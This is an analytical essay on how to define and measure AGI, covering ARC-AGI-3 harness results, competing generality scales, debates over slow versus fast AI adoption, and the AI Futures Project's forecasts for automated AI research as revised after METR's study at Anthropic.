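Anyone asking whether "Astra" can solve ARC-AGI-3 has to decide what Astra is. It could be the trained model alone, the model with a memory, or the model with a memory and a computer for writing programs. The same problem affects the Metaculus rule that a general system must be "unified".

The case for the Standard harness is that it treats all models alike and lets them decide what to remember. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The case for the adapter is that people don't forget their reasoning after every move, and that customers use the model with these features switched on. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says that any developer can use its features. Both may be right if any customer can switch the features on, but only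 for OpenAI's models. In that case, the adapter would test the product fairly but would be a poor way to compare companies.

Whether the harness contains knowledge of the task matters more for generality. At launch ARC Prize barred custom harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the AI's intelligence, not that of the engineers who had built a system for the games. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent with a harness written by hand by engineers who knew the game, but zero on an unfamiliar game. The strategy came from the people who wrote the harness. Retained reasoning and summaries contain nothing about any particular game, so Astra's 99.9 per cent is much better evidence of learning than Opus's 97.1 per cent.

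Other high scores are harder to classify. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 per cent to clearing every level when it ran in a harness that Nvidia built. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system that scored 100 per cent on the public demonstration games in July, weeks before Astra. Tycho keeps one long conversation for each game and can call a second component to build a working model of the rules. The method seems general, but its designers could study the public games while they built it.

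In another of ARC Prize's experiments, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote a separate set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle fights and a third to predict the patrols. On its own, the finished software would look like a collection of narrow tools, but one general system had made them all. In Drexler's picture, services also create new services, but here a single model did the work of his whole development process.

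Newer models seem to depend less on the harness. thezvi reports verified scores for Fable 5.2 of 79 per cent on the Standard harness, described as a new high, and 97.7 per cent with the provider's own features. The gap between harnesses was 37 points for Astra and 19 for Fable 5.2. These models come from different companies, so this isn't a trend, but it would make sense if models were getting better at keeping notes. A limitation that outside software fixes in one generation of models may be fixed within the model itself in the next.

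ARC-AGI-3 gives some support to the idea that one ability lies behind many skills. Models learned its games without having been built to play them, and the largest gains came within about six months. However, developers had 25 public examples to study and could have trained their models on similar games of their own. They also had a reason to do so, since a good score earned a great deal of publicity.

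### Two attempts to grade generality

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes replacing the question of whether AGI exists with separate ratings for performance and generality. An "emerging" system equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A "competent" one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one beats everybody. A narrow system can be superhuman, like the protein-folding program AlphaFold. A general system earns a grade only if it reaches that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging AGI and found no competent AGI.

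In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognitive ability into ten parts, such as knowledge, mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed. The division is based on a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed from test scores. Each part is worth 10 per cent of the total score, and 100 per cent means matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

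The two schemes treat unevenness in opposite ways. Because the DeepMind grade depends on "most" tasks, a system can be competent AGI and still have a serious weakness. DeepMind left the list of tasks for later work, so nobody can calculate a model's level exactly. Others can check the Hendrycks total, but it doesn't show how the abilities combine. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth gets 90 per cent, and so does one with 90 per cent in each. If the missing ability is long-term memory, the first system could do brilliant work every day but be unable to remember its colleagues' names, so the second would probably make the better employee. In Davidson's terms, an average treats the abilities as substitutes, while in many jobs the weakest one is a bottleneck.

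The published Hendrycks scores stop at GPT-5, so they leave out a year of rapid progress. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, but Astra's ability to learn unfamiliar games should count towards the part that tests reasoning on new problems. Memory would be the hardest part to mark. The paper treats very long inputs and searchable databases as workarounds for missing memory, and the Provider Adapter's summaries look like another, since they preserve what Astra learned in a game without changing the model itself. Mollick's "almost" would put Fable 5.2 a little below competent AGI on the DeepMind scale, because his definition is at least as demanding. Hong's finding that no model met an employer's standard is consistent with this, though it comes from one organisation's work.

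Asking researchers directly doesn't avoid the problem of definition. In a Cybernews poll of October 2026, 23 of 103 researchers (22.3 per cent) said that AGI already exists. Even if the 103 were a random sample of the field, the true share could be between about 15 and 31 per cent. The answers also don't show what the 23 believe about current models, because some may have had a definition like Mollick's in mind and others one like ARC Prize's.

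## Narayanan and Kapoor's case that AGI is not a milestone

In their newsletter essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of AI ability will bring sudden economic effects. If a company announces that it has built AGI, they argue, other people have no reason to change their plans. Their view is consistent with the Cybernews poll, in which more than a fifth of the researchers thought AGI already existed, though nobody can name the day when it began to change the economy.

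Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and the bomb affected the war almost at once. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and to have no immediate effect. They are unsure whether AGI would transform the economy even in the long run, since that depends on how people use it.

### What calling o3 an AGI predicted

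In spring 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model trained to search the web and use other software while it reasoned. The economist Tyler Cowen said that if people know AGI when they see it, he had seen it. Ethan Mollick called the model a jagged AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this was crazy. They imagine a much more competent system of the same design, which can find anything online and run any code it downloads. Language models play chess badly, but this one would download a chess program and beat everybody. It might satisfy several definitions of AGI. But it still couldn't learn from experience, so if one customer helped it work out how to use a new software library, the next customer would have to give it the same help again. They expect such a system to fail badly at many real jobs, and they point out that AI companies would have strong financial reasons to call it AGI anyway.

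People have since learned as little from the label as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In November 2026, about a year and a half after calling o3 "jagged AGI", Mollick used the same phrase for Fable 5.2, although that model can do far more than o3 could. A business that heard the phrase both times would have learned nothing about how the two models differed or which work to give either of them.

This is a good argument against a vague label, but reaching a more precise threshold, such as AI that can improve itself without human researchers, might still have sudden effects. The essay allows for this and calls for early warning systems. It adds that definitions of AGI don't measure self-improvement, so a company could have AGI and be far from self-improvement, or the reverse.

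Narayanan and Kapoor also object to how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it as outperforming people at economically valuable work, but Narayanan and Kapoor say this depends on the world as well as on the AI. Whether a machine can do a medical researcher's job, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Other definitions concern how a system thinks, which is hard to observe. Most rely on test scores, which developers can raise without making anything useful.

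The AI Impacts surveys ask when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone lets them, which is meant to avoid the problem with OpenAI's definition. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody can know this until AI is in use everywhere, because no laboratory can reproduce the complications of real work. That seems too strong, since a few firms could try a system on their own work long before the whole economy adopts it. Hong did this on a small scale at Epoch AI, though success in one firm might not carry over to another.

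### Four stages between ability and effect

Narayanan and Kapoor give the reasons for expecting slow effects in a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published. By "normal" they don't mean trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They mean that AI will change the economy over decades and that people can keep control of it as a tool. They divide the process into stages, which Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference illustrate with software:

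- **Invention.** Researchers develop a new method, such as large language models.
- **Innovation.** Companies build products with it, such as an AI code editor.
- **Adoption.** People begin to use the products, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves.
- **Adaptation.** Organisations, laws and habits change, until software fitted to each person is common.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that later stages also affect earlier ones, because researchers need to learn from real use before they can make the next advance. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation.

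A hypothetical example shows why faster progress in the laboratory might matter little. Suppose that AI will be good enough for some hospital job in four years. A company then needs two years to build a product, hospitals take six to adopt it, and reorganising the work and settling who is liable for mistakes takes another eight, so the full effect comes after 20 years. If the ability arrived tomorrow, 16 years would remain. If AI also halved the time for building and adopting the product, 12 years would remain, eight of them for reorganisation and settling liability. Real stages overlap, so the total would be shorter, but it could not be less than those eight years if nobody can speed up that stage.

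### A general model with particular uses

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a single model can have general abilities, but they expect people to make it useful one field at a time. AI code editors succeeded partly because programmers could check the machine's work at several levels of detail. Other industries will have different obstacles, which someone who knows the industry has to find. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who disagree about whether a model is AGI have different fields in mind, and that the gap between general ability and a useful product is much wider in some fields than in others.

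This resembles the tools model of progress, except that the separate tools are products and ways of working instead of separate AI systems. One general model could reach the human level in all ten skills in the invented list of tasks in the same year, and machines might still take over the tasks decades apart. In terms of Barnett's figures, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adaptation to stay expensive, with much of the cost outside the model.

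One objection is that each more general method reduces the work needed for the next application, so adapting AI to a new task should eventually take almost no work. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this has happened with translation and board games. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours from little more than the rules. But self-driving cars took more than two decades, because mistakes on the road are dangerous and developers could expand their trials only gradually.

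The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that learning in the real world must take decades. It points out in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. On this view, machines learn slowly because they need too much data, and future machines may need less. The argument is strong on learning but weaker on adoption, because a company also has to convince regulators and passengers that its self-driving cars are safe, and rare faults may appear only after a great many miles.

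### Claims about ability and claims about effects

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is mainly about AI's effects, which they expect to be slow even if its abilities keep growing rapidly (*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, 2025). Interest in their earlier essay surged after the release of GPT-5, and they suspected that at least some of it came from people disappointed by the model. They warned that these readers might not have understood the argument, and added that a breakthrough the next day would not be evidence against it either.

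But their view of the economy also depends partly on claims about what AI will be able to do. They expect that when machines take over some tasks, workers will move to others that machines can't yet do, which is possible only while such tasks exist. They think people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years, which would put the full automation of labour after 2075. If the 2042 date for HLMI is right, workers can't keep moving in this way for nearly as long, because machines could by then do the new tasks too.

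### Who sets the pace of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of slow adoption includes their study of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as insurance risk or child maltreatment. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. They also cite the health-software company Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, which did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

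The AI Futures Project objects that these examples come from the most cautious institutions, while the most aggressive users determine how fast a technology spreads. A hospital has to hold meetings, buy the sepsis tool and train its staff, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures don't show what people use AI for. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but many of the uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The surveys behind the 76 and 12 per cent figures can't have measured the same thing, and both are too old to show what doctors do now. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to ask how often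 people use AI and for what. They note that almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on a given day.

Another reply is that capable AI could speed up its own adoption. A company that buys computers also needs technicians, security experts and specialised software. AI that can do most remote work could supply all of these, connect itself to the company's systems and train the staff. In the hospital example, this would greatly shorten the product and adoption stages. It would help less with reorganisation, because competent technicians can't change the law on medical liability. The guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

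Faster work may not produce more of what people want, either. If lawyers on both sides of a case can draft documents in half the time, each side may file twice as many. Narayanan and Kapoor think competition often uses up productivity gains this way in law and scientific research.

The hardest objection for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer is that some effects of AI don't need wide adoption. AI companies are skilled users of AI, face little regulation and can use a new model as soon as it works. If they use it to speed up their own research, AI's abilities could grow very quickly while hospitals are still deciding whether to adopt it. The AI Futures Project expects the resulting systems to help overcome the other obstacles, including slow bureaucracies.

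Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the research would accelerate so much, because it also needs computing power, money and data from the real world. Researchers also tend to crowd around popular ideas, and may neglect the unfashionable ones that would lead to a breakthrough. And they think products and adoption would still move at human speed even if research methods improved without limit. But they concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. He still expected that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

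### Alexander's two distributions

Forecasters can separate AI's abilities from their effects without accepting that the effects must take decades. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, does this in *My AI Opinions* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives one forecast for its arrival and others for the delays that follow.

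| Event | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| Delay until AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | Not given |
| Delay until AI clearly surpasses the top geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |

He bases his ten-year median for the delay in adoption on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. He halves that figure because AI has spread faster so far. He expects a shorter delay if AI can manage its own adoption and a longer one if regulators resist, though he notes that regulation has held back the driverless taxi company Waymo by only about five years.

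Adding the medians gives 2044 for AI doing half of all knowledge-work jobs, but the sum of two medians isn't usually the median of the total. If the two forecasts are independent, the chance of reaching that point is at least 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 per cent, by 2030 and at least one in four by 2044, with at least a one-in-four chance that it takes longer.

When AGI arrives and how quickly it spreads may not be independent. If AGI arrives in 2027 because AI has sped up AI research, the same systems might also be unusually good at spreading themselves. But firms and governments would be less prepared for it then than in 2045, after two more decades of gradual adoption. Alexander's forecast doesn't show which effect is stronger.

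One milestone requires AI to be able to do 90 per cent of the jobs, but the other requires it to actually do only half, so the delay until it did all the work it could would be longer. In most of the futures he imagines, AI surpasses human geniuses before ordinary offices have finished adopting the earlier systems, though different AIs could do so in different fields. This is compatible with slow adoption, but not with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will stay better than AI at many jobs for 50 years.

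### What the two sides agreed on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of *AI 2027*'s authors, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in *Asterisk* magazine. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. Until then, they wrote, industries will adopt AI gradually, displaced workers will probably find other tasks, and automating part of AI research will speed up that research as a whole only moderately.

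They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived and came into use within the next decade, the effects would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept that their framework may fail beyond some level of ability. They regard strong AGI as a property of a system and its surroundings together, and think that people can build it only through slow feedback from the real world. The *AI 2027* team expects it to grow out of current systems, and gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. The two sides disagree most about whether machines can gain the last abilities needed for strong AGI inside a laboratory.

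In the statement, both sides said that by 2027 or 2028 a single system might outscore experts on nearly all existing benchmarks, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, without being adjusted for each one. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 before then, using OpenAI's adapter. Both sides also thought that at the end of 2029 AI might still fail at a request as simple as booking a flight to Paris, because doing well on average is much easier than never making an absurd mistake.

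Another of their shared predictions, that AI in early 2029 would still be unable to discover new science independently, already looks doubtful. If OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, an AI has made a major mathematical discovery more than two years before then. But mathematics needs no experiments, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be among the slowest parts of science.

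### Adoption and revenue in 2026

The share of American firms using AI, as measured by one US Census Bureau question, rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). AI companies' revenue rose much faster. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025. The Business Times reported more than $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion in late September.

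The slow rise in the number of firms using AI supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that most organisations take time to adopt even a general technology. The ratio of users to non-users rose from 18/82 to 22/78, a factor of about 1.28. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve and continues at that rate, half of firms would use AI in about three and a half years, and nine tenths in about nine. This rough projection rests on two rounded figures, which are weak evidence for a curve. It suggests that adoption alone might take one decade rather than several, though reorganising the work would take longer.

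The revenue figures support the AI Futures Project's point about aggressive users. If all the revenue came from firms, and their number grew by 22 per cent while revenue doubled, the average firm would be paying about 1.6 times as much (2 / 1.22). With the higher revenue figure, it would be paying nearly three times as much. These numbers are only illustrative, because OpenAI also sells to consumers and to customers abroad. Still, existing customers have probably increased their use a great deal. The Census figure would not show this, because it counts a firm that uses AI once a week the same as one that uses it for everything. Revenue is also limited as evidence, because it measures what customers pay rather than what they gain.

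The adoption figure also doesn't favour either side, because both expected gradual adoption before strong AGI. It counts mainly against people who thought general models would transform ordinary firms as soon as they appeared. Neither figure would show research speeding up inside an AI company.

The share of working hours spent using AI would better measure its effect on jobs. In August 2024, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. If the share of hours has since grown as fast as revenue, AI may be changing work much faster than the Census answers suggest.

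## The AI Futures Project's milestones for automated AI research

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will take over AI research. Slow adoption of AI in other fields would not necessarily delay this. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that AI would probably replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. It also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

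### Four milestones

The group's milestones start with a single kind of work and end with nearly all mental work. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has these definitions:

- An Automated Coder (AC) can do all of an AI company's programming and replace its entire coding staff.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all AI research and development, which makes human researchers obsolete.
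- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is twice as far above the best people as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The last definition needs a scale for measuring the gaps in ability. Suppose the median professional scores 100 at some task and the best person scores 150. An ASI would have to score 250 if the gaps are measured as differences. If they are measured as ratios, the best person is 1.5 times as good as the median, and an ASI would have to be 1.5² times as good as the best person, which is a score of about 338.

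In later updates, the forecasters define the first two milestones by what a company would choose. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), an AC exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A SAR exists when a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

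These tests are less demanding than the definitions in the list. Suppose a company finishes 100 software projects a year with engineers and AI together, 5 with engineers alone and 10 with AI alone. If it had to choose between them, it would keep the AI, so by this test it has an AC. But the engineers would not be obsolete, because laying them off would cut the company's output by 90 per cent.

### Why the forecast turns on one field

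An AC or a SAR doesn't need to be good at nursing, teaching or accountancy. The forecasters concentrate on AI research because success there speeds up everything that follows. Once AI can do the research, a company can run many copies of it to look for better ways to train AI for other kinds of work. Automated researchers would then produce general ability, so the first one could be a specialist.

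Drexler had a similar idea when he attributed general intelligence to a collection of services that can develop new services. But he expected that collection to remove the need for a general agent, while the AI Futures Project expects automated research to lead to AI that is better than top experts at nearly everything.

The AI Futures Project's model represents in some detail how AI speeds up work on AI software, but the group describes the conversion from skill at AI research to general ability as "very rough". The date for a TED-AI therefore depends much more on judgement than the date for a SAR does.

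### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The model's original starting point is METR's time horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the first version of the test ranged from fragments of programming work that take a few seconds to research problems on which an expert can make progress in eight hours. METR reports one horizon for 50 per cent success and a far shorter one for 80 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

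The forecasters extend this trend until it reaches the length of task that they think an AC could handle. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three main forecasters, at first required three years of human work at 80 per cent success, and in April 2026 he lowered this to one year. He also estimated that the horizon doubles every four months. METR's best 80 per cent figure in May was about 3.1 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours, so a simple projection gives

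4 × log₂(2,000 / 3.1) ≈ 37 months

That is the middle of 2029, and the three-year requirement would move it to the end of that year. Kokotajlo's own median in April was mid-2028, because the model also changes the shape of the trend. Growth in computing power and staff may slow, which would delay the AC, but AI's help with research brings it forward. The forecasters also think each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the one before, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches.

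By August the forecasters called this method's weaknesses "huge". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend should curve upwards. METR's tasks had also become too easy. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

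Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other methods. Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is *u* now, the part above 1 doubles every *d* months and an AC corresponds to an uplift of *U*, the wait is

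*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 when an AC arrives. These estimates imply that an AC will arrive in 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which is May 2028.

The present uplift is hard to establish. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4. Changing only the estimate of present uplift moves the forecast date by two and a half years.

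| Present uplift | Basis | Wait for an AC | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | METR's study, upper figure | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | METR's study, lower figure | 44 months | April 2030 |

The doubling time also comes largely from self-reports by Anthropic's staff. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to about three and a half months because one of the models had been unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. He argues, correctly, that exaggeration by a constant factor would not distort the growth rate much, but staff may well have become more enthusiastic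 about AI as it improved, and so exaggerated more.

In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the number of respondents and the wording of the questions, and its own research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

The third method uses revenue. In the simplest version, from December 2025, the forecasters took the leading AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion a year and extrapolated its 4.1-fold annual growth, which would bring it to $100 trillion at the end of 2031. They admitted that there was "something silly" about this, since every fast-growing technology sector has eventually levelled off, and nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AGI. Still, revenue measures whether customers find AI worth paying for, which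 test scores don't.

In August all three methods gave similar dates for the AC, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but coding agents became much better and more popular in early 2026, which raised all three measures together. The forecasters also had to choose what level of each measure counts as an AC.

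### Research judgement and feedback

An AC can carry out experiments faster, but somebody still has to decide which ones are worth doing. The forecasters call this skill research taste, and it includes setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The second stage of their model covers the time from an AC to a SAR, an AI that also matches the best human researcher in taste.

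The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste already is when the AC arrives, how quickly that taste improves and how much faster programming helps. Faster programming may not help much if the company lacks computing power for its experiments. A team that can write a hundred experiments a week but has the chips to run only ten can speed up its research by choosing those ten better, but not by programming faster.

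In the third stage, AI does all the research and each improvement helps it find the next. The model's fastest takeoffs usually require each doubling of ability to take less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later one takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 27 months, and the total never exceeds 30 months, however many doublings follow. If each instead takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, ten doublings take about 13 years.

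Two opposing effects decide which of these happens. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, but AI's taste also improves, so it gets more from each experiment. The simulations range from a takeoff of a few months between SAR and ASI to an acceleration that stalls until more computing power is added. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, gave AI a 30 per cent chance of going from AC to ASI in under a year and a 60 per cent chance of doing so in under three.

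### From AI 2027 to November 2026

When the group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its model gave dates of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the AC. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he suspected the model had unnoticed mistakes. The December 2025 model gave 2032 with median inputs. The forecasters attributed this change mainly to better modelling rather than new evidence, particularly to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the programming.

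The forecasters then moved their dates earlier twice in 2026.

| Published | Kokotajlo's median for an AC | Lifland's median for an AC |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, with a new version of METR's test and results for several new models, the AI Futures Project cut its estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for the Automated Coder (AC), which he attributed to how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. This accounted for part of the change in his forecast date for it.

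The forecasts are also very uncertain. In August, Lifland's 80 per cent interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029 and a range that extended to 2050.

The November update was much larger than these. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a SAR only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's new forecast put the SAR more than two years before his August median for the AC, although the AC is supposed to come first. The forecasters said the most important reason for the change was a study by METR.

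### METR's study at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. The investigators saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not try those models themselves.

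In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The clearest public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

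When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. If the earlier rate should have been 13.5, the same later rate gives a ratio of 1.4. METR also suggests that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

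METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration in October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

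In informal polls on Slack, employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company's progress could have sped up much less. By the bottleneck arithmetic in Davidson's model, making 45 per cent of the work twelve times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged makes the whole only about 1.7 times as fast.

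METR also found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within twelve months. It said it was not confident about this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times with new information. AI was mostly assisting human researchers, with some early signs of more independent work.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that an exact account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.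 His agreement carries some weight because he has seen the evidence, but he is not independent of Anthropic.

### How the study changed the forecast

Lifland and colleagues used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. This is close to the result of a simple calculation: if AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The forecasters say their estimate is five months ahead of the speedup in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had judged that events in general were moving only 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario.

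METR considered overall accelerations from 1.3 to 3 plausible. The same calculation gives AI a contribution of 1.23 at the low end and 2.4 at the high end. The low figure is within the speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's study is therefore compatible with either a small or a very large revision of the August forecasts.

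The forecasters tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date for a SAR.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
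| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

Most of these five results fall in the second half of 2027, but they aren't independent, because they rely heavily on data about a single company and on what its staff say about their own work. An error in those figures would affect most of the results.

The last method, which keeps only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times or more by November 2026, also assumes that the model was sound. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave such a speedup less than a 4 per cent chance, so seeing one is a reason to doubt the model. Suppose a forecaster was 90 per cent sure that the model was sound, and thinks that a speedup this large had a 4 per cent chance if it was and a 40 per cent chance if it wasn't. After METR's report, the forecaster should be only about 47 per cent sure. The group looked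 for faults in the model without reaching firm conclusions, and says that it published quickly because the subject was urgent.

The December dates were later mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI would help before it could do all the programming. METR's study suggests that they lowered it too far, so they returned to 2027 partly by restoring an assumption they had dropped, though they don't claim that the old model was right.

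All these dates also assume that nobody slows development down, although the forecasters want companies and governments to do so. If there were a one-in-three chance of a slowdown large enough to rule out a TED-AI before 2028, their 35 to 65 per cent chance of one by then would fall to an overall chance of 23 to 43 per cent.

### Test scores and real research

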